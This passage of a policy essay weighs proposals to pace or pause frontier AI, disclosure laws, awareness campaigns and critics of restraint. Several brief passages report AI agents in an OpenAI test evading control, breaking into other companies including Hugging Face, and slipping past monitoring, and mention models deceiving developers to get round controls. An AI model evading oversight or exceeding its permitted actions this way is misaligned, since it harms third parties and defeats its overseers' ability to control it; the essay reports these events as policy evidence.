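The least demanding proposal has the most signatures from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, so that a slowdown is possible later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he signed partly to help establish "common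 knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, which was also the purpose of the extinction statement of 2023. Mowshowitz, in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the letter does not call for a change of pace now. Someone who thinks the present pace is fine could therefore sign it without contradiction.

### How much time the waiting periods would buy

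Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which has a mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to an AI model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone them by two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

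Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model for superintelligence and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" that he thinks valuable.

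These results agree, but they all come from one model, so they aren't independent evidence. Lifland also gives them wide margins of error. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible. During a waiting period, a company can't use its newest AI system for research, but it can still use the previous one. For the wait to delay progress by a whole year, each new system would have to be far more useful for research than the last, or the agency would have to set a much longer waiting period.

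Anthropic's other delay seems to achieve even less. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Both may be right, because six weeks can take away much of a company's lead while barely changing when the technology becomes dangerous.

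### When waiting is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps explain why people who agree about the danger of AI disagree about whether to wait. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a future with safe, advanced AI has a value of 100 and a permanent catastrophe has a value of 0. Going ahead now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a year of safety research would lower this to 8%. Suppose also that a year's delay lowers the value of the good future by 1, because diseases go uncured for longer and growth comes later. Going ahead now then has an expected value of 90 (90% of 100), and waiting a year has an expected value of about 91.1 (92% of 99), so waiting is slightly better. The table changes one assumption at a time.

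| Assumptions (illustrative) | Risk now | Risk after a year | Cost of delay | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 8% | 1 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| Much higher risk | 50% | 48% | 1 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| Less useful research | 10% | 9.5% | 1 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Costlier delay | 10% | 8% | 3 | 90.0 | 89.2 |

Raising the assumed chance of catastrophe from 10% to 50% makes little difference to the case for waiting. But waiting becomes the worse choice if a year of research lowers that chance by only half a percentage point instead of two, or if the harm from delay triples. The decision therefore depends on whether a year of research removes enough risk to outweigh the harm from a year's delay. The overall chance of catastrophe, which people argue about far more, matters mainly because it limits how much risk research can remove.

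The calculation also depends on the harm being irreversible. If society could recover from the disaster and lost only 10 units, reducing the risk by two percentage points would save only 0.2 units on average. It would then be better to go ahead and learn from the failure.

Research would probably achieve less each year as the easier problems ran out. If the second year removed 1.5 points of risk, the third 1 point and the fourth half a point, the expected value would peak after three years, and a fourth year of waiting would lose more than it gained. On numbers like these, a halt is worthwhile but should end. Supporting an indefinite ban requires believing that the research will remain worth the wait for much longer, or that almost nothing is lost by waiting.

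How much harm a delay would do depends partly on a moral question, whether to count future generations. Delaying AI could delay cures, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. For someone who counts only people now living, a year's delay would therefore mean a loss of about 0.7%, even if AI could prevent every death. Someone who also counts future generations would put the share much lower, because a year is a small part of a long future.

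### What people would do during a pause

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has raised one objection by asking, "pause to do what?" His question concerns the most important number in the calculation, the amount of risk that a year's research removes. If nobody can name useful work that a pause would allow, that number is close to zero.

Amodei accepts that the objection held in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was, he writes, like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models are different because they misbehave in instructive ways and researchers can work on the causes. The summer's breaches support at least the first of these claims, since investigators now have real cases of agents evading control to examine.

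But if stronger models are always better to study, his answer will always give a reason to build one more before slowing down. It works only for someone who thinks today's models are already strong enough to learn from and still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

It is also unclear how much alignment researchers could achieve in the time gained. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an international deal. Anthropic's delay will be a modest test, though the company itself will judge whether it has done enough. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January. But the repair of 18,000 security issues is evidence about security, and provides little evidence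 about whether the next model will pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Chips and methods that pile up

A pause on training might only postpone progress. Manufacturers would keep making chips, and researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to train models, creating a stockpile that people in the field call an overhang. When the pause ended, companies could use all of it at once. If the compute available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, then after a two-year pause a company could train a model with 16 times the compute of its predecessor. Society would then have less time to adjust to each new capability than if development had never stopped.

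During its six-week delay, Anthropic stopped one stage of training but continued its research, and in Lifland's model it recovers nearly all the lost time. A longer halt that covered only large training runs could fail in the same way.

Supporters of restraint answer that governments could raise the limit in stages when a pause ended, so that nobody trained a model 16 times larger overnight. A pause would also give companies less reason to buy chips, although they would still need many to run existing models for customers. A more direct remedy is to limit the research as well. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible. He sees more promise in capping the compute they use for it than in Amodei's plan to block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Such a cap would slow the search for better methods but would not affect the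 supply of chips.

The objection is therefore strongest against a short halt to training with no plan for restarting, and weaker against pacing, which never builds up a large stock to release. That is an advantage of Amodei's approach, but it also has a drawback that other critics find unacceptable.

### Whether slowing down is enough

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. Amodei's September plan seemed to him like slowing to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day commitment, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He calculates that the waits would add 84 days if it took six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, and he calls six generations an optimistic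 assumption. He also assumes that all progress stops during each wait, whereas Gould and Bostock say that research continues with the older model.

The fog comparison fits because nobody knows where the danger begins. A slower pace helps only if developers can locate that point before they reach it. Amodei believes that evaluators, testing and alignment research would provide that knowledge, and that with "the right choices" developers can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The evidence so far supports the complaint, because OpenAI's monitoring failed to give timely warning even of agents that were far from superintelligent.

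Amodei's main reason for not stopping is that an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful systems first. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". They hope a leading company's decision to stop would alarm the public and governments more than any statement could. Lifland similarly thinks an early American pause would show China that the United States is serious, but he would resume development, as slowly as possible, if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race.

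### Who gains from a slower race

Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules because it is already ahead. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, an article about Amodei's earlier proposals, the Washington Examiner warned of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes regulation to protect itself. It compared this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that makers of cheap generics could not enter the market. The article objected in particular to restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Axios had predicted such accusations in June, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

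The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November, who would benefit from a lead that competitors could not close. An agreement among companies to slow down also raises an antitrust problem, and chatbot subscribers have already sued, alleging that companies made one.

But several of Amodei's proposals are odd choices for a company seeking protection. He opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws and wants states to be free to go further in most areas. He also says complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm they cause. Established companies usually lobby for a single national rule and a legal shield. The waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would slow the leaders and let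 a company with a weaker model catch up.

Amodei's motives matter less to the general case for slowing down, because people with no AI models to sell ask for more than he does. What PauseAI and the AI Futures Project want would cost Anthropic far more than a 14-day wait. Commercial interest is more likely to limit what the companies accept for themselves. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's is 14, a gap The Straits Times attributed to pressure on AI laboratories from investors and competitors. A law could bind every American company to the longer period, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks one is more likely once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have so far had a chilly reception outside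 Anthropic.

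## The case for making AI's harms understood

Some people who publicise AI's harms are working towards a ban, while others hope that labels and disclosure will make a ban unnecessary. Still others think people have a right to know about a technology that affects them, whatever they then choose to do.

People with different aims might support the same warning label, but they would judge it differently. Someone who believes in a right to know would say the label works if people understand it, even if they keep using the product as before. Someone who wants labels instead of a ban would say it works only if it reduces harm. A campaigner working towards a ban might consider the label a failure if it reassured people.

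### A right to know and a say

Most people accept that adults may smoke or climb mountains, provided they know the risks. The same principle applies to many uses of AI. Someone who does not realise that she is confiding in a program, or that software rejected her job application, can neither accept the risk nor object to it.

But many decisions about AI affect whole communities, and some writers want the public to have a say in these decisions as well as information about them. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, complains that people can choose quite freely among the options on a screen but have very little influence over who decides what appears there. Daly, an artist and researcher who builds decentralised digital infrastructure, wants teachers to help decide whether a tool belongs in the classroom, and residents to have a say on a proposed data centre.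 Under Daly's proposal, a school board or public agency would publish a plain-language account before signing an AI contract, covering what data the system needs, who can use the data and who can suspend the system if something goes wrong. It would then give people time to question the terms, and explain which of their concerns had changed the agreement. The explanation matters most, because without it a board could consult people and then ignore what they said.

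Social scientists at the University of Wisconsin-Madison made a similar case in The Conversation in 2023. In their 2020 survey, about 65% of American adults thought the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology. Fewer than one in ten mostly trusted Congress, or Facebook, to keep society's interests in mind as AI developed. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to opinion now, but it shows that people wanted a say before the current alarm began.

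The social scientists also cite a 1970s meeting at Asilomar in California, where scientists discussed the future of genetic engineering with very little public involvement. They think wider participation would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have kept today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease affordable. That is a long chain of speculation, but they are right that experts in a technology have no special authority on which of its effects matter most to other people.

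On this view, people need to learn more than how to write good prompts. *AI Literacy* (Lund and Teel, 2026) argues that the usual courses train people as consumers of AI, and that they should also be taught to question the assumptions built into a system and to take part in governing it.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggests questions that people can ask about an AI system without knowing how the software works. She set them out in *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with her and the sociologist Alex Hanna about their book *The AI Con*. She would have people ask what the system automates, what goes in, what comes out, and whether anyone could sensibly get from one to the other. A recording of speech contains enough information to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face doesn't contain enough to tell whether someone is a criminal, because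 criminality is a social category that nobody can see. She would then have them ask whose labour went into the system, whether anyone tested it for the use they have in mind, who benefits, and what recourse there is for those it harms. If the seller can't answer, Bender considers that a strong reason to refuse the system.

Refusal is important to both of them. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, a post in the newsletter for their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender writes that her goal with people who use chatbots "isn't a full ban" but "making 'no' a viable option". She declines facial recognition at American airports every time, partly to make it easier for the next person to decline. She compares AI to plastic, which is now so much a part of daily life that avoiding it takes a great deal of time and money. She thinks people still have the chance to avoid AI but will lose it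 if nobody takes it.

All these proposals work best where someone is offering AI to a particular person or institution. A school board can turn down tutoring software, but it has no say in whether OpenAI trains its next model.

### Labels and disclosure instead of a ban

The argument for disclosure instead of a ban starts from the fact that one AI system has many uses. Software used to fake a politician's speech can also dub a film, and a ban would stop both. If labels were required, the film-maker could carry on and viewers could see that the speech is fake.

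Soon after ChatGPT's release, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought the real risk lay in spreading false material rather than producing it, according to *The Question Isn't Asset or Threat; It's Oversight* in Issues in Science and Technology. He expected that software could flag AI-generated text and images much as spam filters catch junk mail.

Labels help with harms that depend on deception, but much less with harms that remain after everyone knows the truth. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even when it is labelled "AI-generated", which helps explain why EU legislators chose to prohibit systems that make such images without consent.

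Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a different reason for preferring disclosure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 he already thought AI might become dangerous, but nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He thought a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main risks, as he had seen happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort is very likely to go to things that hardly matter. So Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, expecting legislators to use the evidence to write better, stricter rules later.

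### What the law makes people disclose

The main legal tools differ in who has to provide the information and who receives it.

| Tool | Who has to act | What they must do | Who learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that supply or use AI | Support AI literacy | Their staff and others who operate AI for them |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Organisations that supply or use certain AI systems | Reveal that a chatbot is AI; mark AI-generated output; label deepfakes and some text | Users, readers and viewers |
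| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety procedures; report serious incidents | The public for procedures, the state for incidents |
| State laws on companion chatbots | Companies that run them | Remind users that the chatbot is not human | Users |
| Public incident databases | Nobody | Volunteers and researchers collect reports of harm | Anyone who looks |

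Article 4 of the EU AI Act has little to do with informing the public. EU legislators softened it in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and other people who operate AI systems, as quoted in *AI literacy* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. They do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a given level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of AI's possible harms among "affected persons", such as patients or job applicants. But the duty doesn't extend to them, so a hospital can comply by training its radiologists without informing its patients.

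Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the EU's main attempt to inform the public. Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* stresses that it requires openness about AI without restricting it. Suppliers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated text, images, sound and video. Suppliers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add these marks. Organisations must label any deepfakes they publish, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for uses of AI that Article 5 bans.

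The EU's AI transparency obligations are meant to help people recognise AI and so reduce deception and manipulation, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). Honest companies will comply, but a fraudster who clones a voice has no reason to label it and can use software that adds no marks. If most honest material carried a label, people might trust the fraudster's unlabelled recording more. A machine-readable mark also doesn't help viewers unless the website showing the video reads it and displays a notice.

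American notice laws focus on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. California requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to remind children every three hours during a long conversation. New York requires a similar reminder for users of any age. These laws are based on the assumption that users who form an attachment have forgotten, or never knew, that they were talking to software. Many users already know this, so they learn nothing from the notice.

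California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law. The California and New York laws let each company decide how cautious to be, so a developer with weak precautions can comply by describing them accurately. Publication still helps, because competitors, journalists and insurers can compare companies, and a company that breaks its published promises risks a penalty.

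The public learns much less from incident reports. California will publish them only in anonymised summaries. Most of the incidents its law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify. The victim, not the developer, first made that breach public.

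Public databases such as the AI Incident Database fill part of this gap, but they rely largely on news coverage, so they record a chatbot's public mistakes more reliably than failures inside a laboratory.

### Warning as a step towards a ban

ControlAI, the British group behind the superintelligence bill, raises awareness of AI's dangers to prepare for a ban. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who briefs politicians for the group, argues that the extinction risk has to become common knowledge before anyone can deal with it. The group therefore asks each politician it briefs to sign a public statement, so that colleagues can see who shares the worry.

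Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings. About 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for the Lords and 22% for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Staffers and MPs warned her early on that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues and signatures came faster, as the common knowledge argument predicts.

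By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's call for regulation. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza found that about half of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. The assessment also compares ControlAI with other British campaigns. The climate group Zero Hour won the backing of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI, with roughly three people on the work, gained about 94 a year. lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest, as they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The comparison also favours ControlAI because Zero Hour was asking parliamentarians to support an actual bill, which is a bigger commitment than a general call for regulation.

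As politicians learned more, García Martínez writes, her group moved the conversation on to prohibition. But Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean guardrails, official recognition of superintelligence as a threat, and serious investment in Britain's own AI. These goals are compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but they fall far short of a halt to AI development.

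ControlAI has also had little access to ministers, who decide what the government supports. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. But in March 2026, eleven backbench MPs sponsored an amendment, drafted with the group's help, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

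One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to object, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez agreed, and now suggests specific next steps much earlier in each meeting. The group is also repeating the method abroad. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the total at 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, also wants awareness to lead to law, though he doesn't call for a general ban. In his April 2025 talk *The Narrow Path*, he argued that AI developers race because each thinks someone else will build the technology anyway. He said that if everyone knew that everyone else considered the race insane, the rational choice would be to coordinate on something else, even before anyone knew what. His slogan is "Clarity generates agency".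 As precedents, he pointed to the treaty against nuclear tests, the restraint that China and the United States have shown on editing human embryos, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

In each of those cases, governments could name a fairly specific activity to stop. Harris's list of AI risks is broader, and the remedies for some would worsen others. He warns that freely available AI would help fraudsters and hackers, but also that restricting it to a few companies or governments would give them frightening power, so people who share both fears could still want opposite laws.

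His organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, has since tried to be more specific. It published *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* for people who want to know what to do after watching *The AI Doc*, a March 2026 documentary featuring Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin. The roadmap proposes changes to laws, product design and social norms, on the theory that each makes the others easier. For example, if people come to disapprove of chatbots that pose as friends, it becomes easier to pass a law holding their makers liable for harm, and the threat of lawsuits then leads companies to design them differently. Harris would also require proof that an AI system is controllable before anyone installs it in sensitive infrastructure.

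Harris takes hope from social media, where age limits and a major trial have come after years of warnings. By his count, that took 13 years, and the harm he was warning about continued throughout. Legislators could still act on social media after that delay, but they may not have 13 years if AI develops as quickly as he fears.

### Which harms people should understand

The awareness campaigners disagree sharply about which harms the public should know about. ControlAI talks mainly about extinction. Bender and Hanna talk about pollution from data centres, the conditions of the low-paid workers who label training data, and the use of artists' work without permission. Hanna expects AI to make jobs worse rather than take them. Harris includes job loss, children's attachment to chatbots and loss of control over AI in one long list.

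Bender and Hanna think warnings about extinction do harm. *The AI Con* calls the people who fear AI and the people who promote it "two sides of the same coin", in passages reprinted in September in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026). Bender and Hanna say that both groups believe autonomous and powerful AI is inevitable, and that this belief helps the companies building it. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that talk of extinction works as a sales pitch and distracts from damage AI is already doing.

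The charge of distraction holds only if concern about one harm reduces concern about another. Researchers can test this by experiment, and it isn't obviously true. Someone who learns that a company cannot control its AI agents may well trust it less with children or job applications too. Phillips (2026), also writing from the left, accepts in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that the industry exaggerates, but argues that the dangers are real.

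The book's 2025 judgement that the evidence for the feared scenarios is "thin" or even "nonexistent" is harder to defend after the Hugging Face breach. Bender and her co-authors recommend an article disputing that OpenAI's models "escaped containment", and people can reasonably argue about whether that phrase attributes too much intention to software. But nobody directed the agents to break into other companies, which is evidence that developers can lose control of AI systems.

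This disagreement affects which laws people want. A notice that a chatbot is artificial doesn't show users whether its developer could contain a more capable model, and a developer's plan for preventing catastrophe doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring system.

### People who cannot opt out

A common objection to this approach is that it moves responsibility from companies to individuals, because a company that prints a warning can say that anyone harmed had been told of the risk. A warning is also useless against a risk everyone faces. A person who never uses a chatbot can still lose a job to one, breathe the exhaust from a data centre's turbines or suffer when an AI agent attacks a hospital. Hugging Face's customers had no say in OpenAI's test, and a warning label could not have protected them.

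Bender accepts part of this, writing that society will not solve the climate crisis by relying on individual responsibility for what corporations do. But she argues that information can support collective action as well as individual choices. She cites organisers in Tucson, Arizona, who blocked a proposed data centre linked to Amazon. Hanna cites the Hollywood writers whose 148-day strike in 2023 won contract terms on the use of AI.

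In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) doubts that education produces this kind of power. He argues that AI companies' hype matters because it concentrates money and power in the industry, whether or not it is accurate. On this view, explaining the errors to people leaves the companies as strong as before, so he recommends "not literacy, but contestation", meaning organised opposition. He separates the two too sharply, because opponents of a data centre have to find out how much water and electricity it would use before they can argue about it. But Green is right that knowledge alone gives them no vote, contract or legal right they could use to stop it.

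Supporters of a ban argue that superintelligence should be prohibited instead of labelled because nobody can opt out of it. Harris and ControlAI can largely accept this argument, since they want to inform people as voters and legislators, who can change the rules for everyone. It is a stronger objection to using disclosure as a permanent substitute for limits.

### Why Amodei no longer thinks disclosure is enough

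Amodei concluded in his June essay that "it is time to go beyond transparency". He argued that risks that were vague in 2023 had become definite. His main example was his own company's Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability showed that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He expects biological risks to follow, perhaps soon.

He now wants laws modelled on the rules for aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. This power would cover only those four dangers and would include protections against political favouritism.

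Amodei had always described the disclosure laws as a way to gather evidence for stricter rules, so his conclusion does not mean that they failed. But he reached it less than a year after California passed SB 53, which shows that a law that only requires disclosure may be adequate only briefly. The evidence that persuaded him came from Anthropic's own work on Mythos rather than from reports that the new laws required.

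Some of the legislators behind those laws have taken a similar position. In September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. The five sponsors, from New York, Illinois and California, said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They still want government action, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can respond.

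Amodei still thinks the public should hear about the dangers. He "completely" rejects the view of some people in the industry that AI merely needs better marketing. He writes that people worry because the risks are real, and that their concern is "democratic accountability working as it should", though he fears it could turn into "formless anger and violence". His proposed law would keep a duty to report safety incidents promptly, since an agency that can block a model needs to know what earlier models have done.

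## The case against both restraint and alarm

Some people think halting AI and campaigning on its dangers are both mistakes. Many of them argue that delay would cost lives and income, and that politicians are giving in to a panic. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to deal with its harms by ordinary means.

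### What delay would cost

Delaying a useful technology harms the people it would have helped. If a future AI model would help researchers find a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, a one-year delay means 100,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. Similarly, if AI would raise a country's growth rate from 2% to 3%, a one-year delay would leave income about 1% lower in every later year, or roughly $300 billion a year in an economy the size of America's. These numbers are illustrative. Legislators may overlook such losses because families can sue over a death that a chatbot caused but cannot know that a drug nobody has invented would have saved a relative.

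Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, used this argument against the Sanders-Casar bill on the day the sponsors announced it. He wrote in ITIF's statement that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He thought it made no sense to ban it while politicians were worrying about affordability. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development, and he expects China to keep developing AI regardless of what America does.

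Castro gives no figures for the lives or income that would be lost under the bill. To estimate them, he would have to assume how much of the expected progress depends on models more capable than today's, and how quickly hospitals and companies would adopt them.

Castro contrasts benefits that are "already tangible" with dire risks that mostly "remain speculative". But the tangible benefits come from existing models, while the dire risks come from future ones. If a ban left existing models on sale, people would keep those benefits and lose only future benefits, which are also speculative. The contrast is stronger if, as Reason argues, the bill would outlaw models already in use. Castro also writes of a "sweeping ban on future advances", which would be accurate only if the pause Sanders and Casar propose for systems below superintelligence never ended.

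Other critics reject the premise that superintelligence is coming. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible. He dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have peddled since the 1960s. But AI now does a growing share of the work of improving AI, so the idea is no longer only a trope, though it may not lead to superintelligence.

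### Whether the fear is a moral panic

A moral panic is a wave of public fear out of proportion to the threat. It can push politicians into laws that remain after the fear has passed. Grady and Castro (2023) warned of one in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, and asked policymakers to "hit pause" on new rules for generative AI (software that produces text, images and music) until the hysteria had died down.

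The conservative columnist Josh Hammer thinks a moral panic about AI took hold in 2026. *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI had the potential to "destroy humanity". Hammer blames the heads of AI companies for frightening people about their own product, and compares the panic to the Salem witch trials and to the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates of the Covid pandemic. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) also compares it to Covid.

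Hammer wants leaders to resist the panic, and quotes Edmund Burke's principle that a representative owes voters his judgement. He accepts that some specific regulations are necessary, and writes that AI models should not tell a troubled teenager how to harm herself. But he thinks stopping innovation across the industry would be "nothing short of suicidal". Like Castro, he does not quantify what society would lose.

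Hammer's account of how the fear arose does not fit the polls well. He contrasts the 63% with a December 2025 survey in which Americans split about evenly over data centres, but the two polls covered different questions, so the contrast cannot show that people changed their minds. Fortune (2026) reports that opinion turned against data centres in three trackers in February and March 2026, months before the September warnings that Hammer blames. By September, 77% of people in one survey were worried about rising electricity rates. The warnings may well have made more people fear extinction, but they don't explain the earlier opposition to data centres.

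Covid is also an awkward comparison, because the virus killed millions of people. Someone can oppose a ban on AI and still accept that the danger is real, just as someone can think school closures were a mistake and still accept that the disease was real. The witch trials show that crowds can be wrong, but Hammer does not try to answer the reasons AI researchers give for this fear, so he has not shown that it is baseless.

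### Why AI might spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and that it will probably follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

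They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, and both from diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. A laboratory can improve its methods suddenly, but the economic effects come only after companies have built products and people have changed how they work.

Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. The two had earlier looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to test. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor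 already suspected an infection.

Organisations are also slow to change. Electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

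If this is right, it weakens Castro's case as well as the case for a ban. If the main obstacle is adoption, hospitals and companies can spend a pause learning to use the models they already have, so a year without better models delays the benefits by much less than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's impact, though they don't draw this conclusion about a pause.

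They also think most talk of superintelligence wrongly compares AI with people working without it. An AI system may outperform an unaided person, but they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use AI. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Critics dispute both predictions.

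In a talk to educators, published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), Audrey Watters also objects to the word "normal", but on behalf of people who want to refuse AI. Comparing AI to electricity does make its spread sound inevitable, which is awkward for a school deciding whether to use it at all.

### Preparing for harm instead of restricting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing so that an accident or attack does limited damage. They contrast this with nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download.

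Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. If the developer made the model refuse such requests, honest users would lose a useful tool and criminals would find another. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. The equivalent defenses against biological weapons are screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

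They expect nonproliferation to become more intrusive as it becomes less effective. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to monitor more and more people. If only a few companies could build models, a flaw in one model could also affect everyone who relied on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

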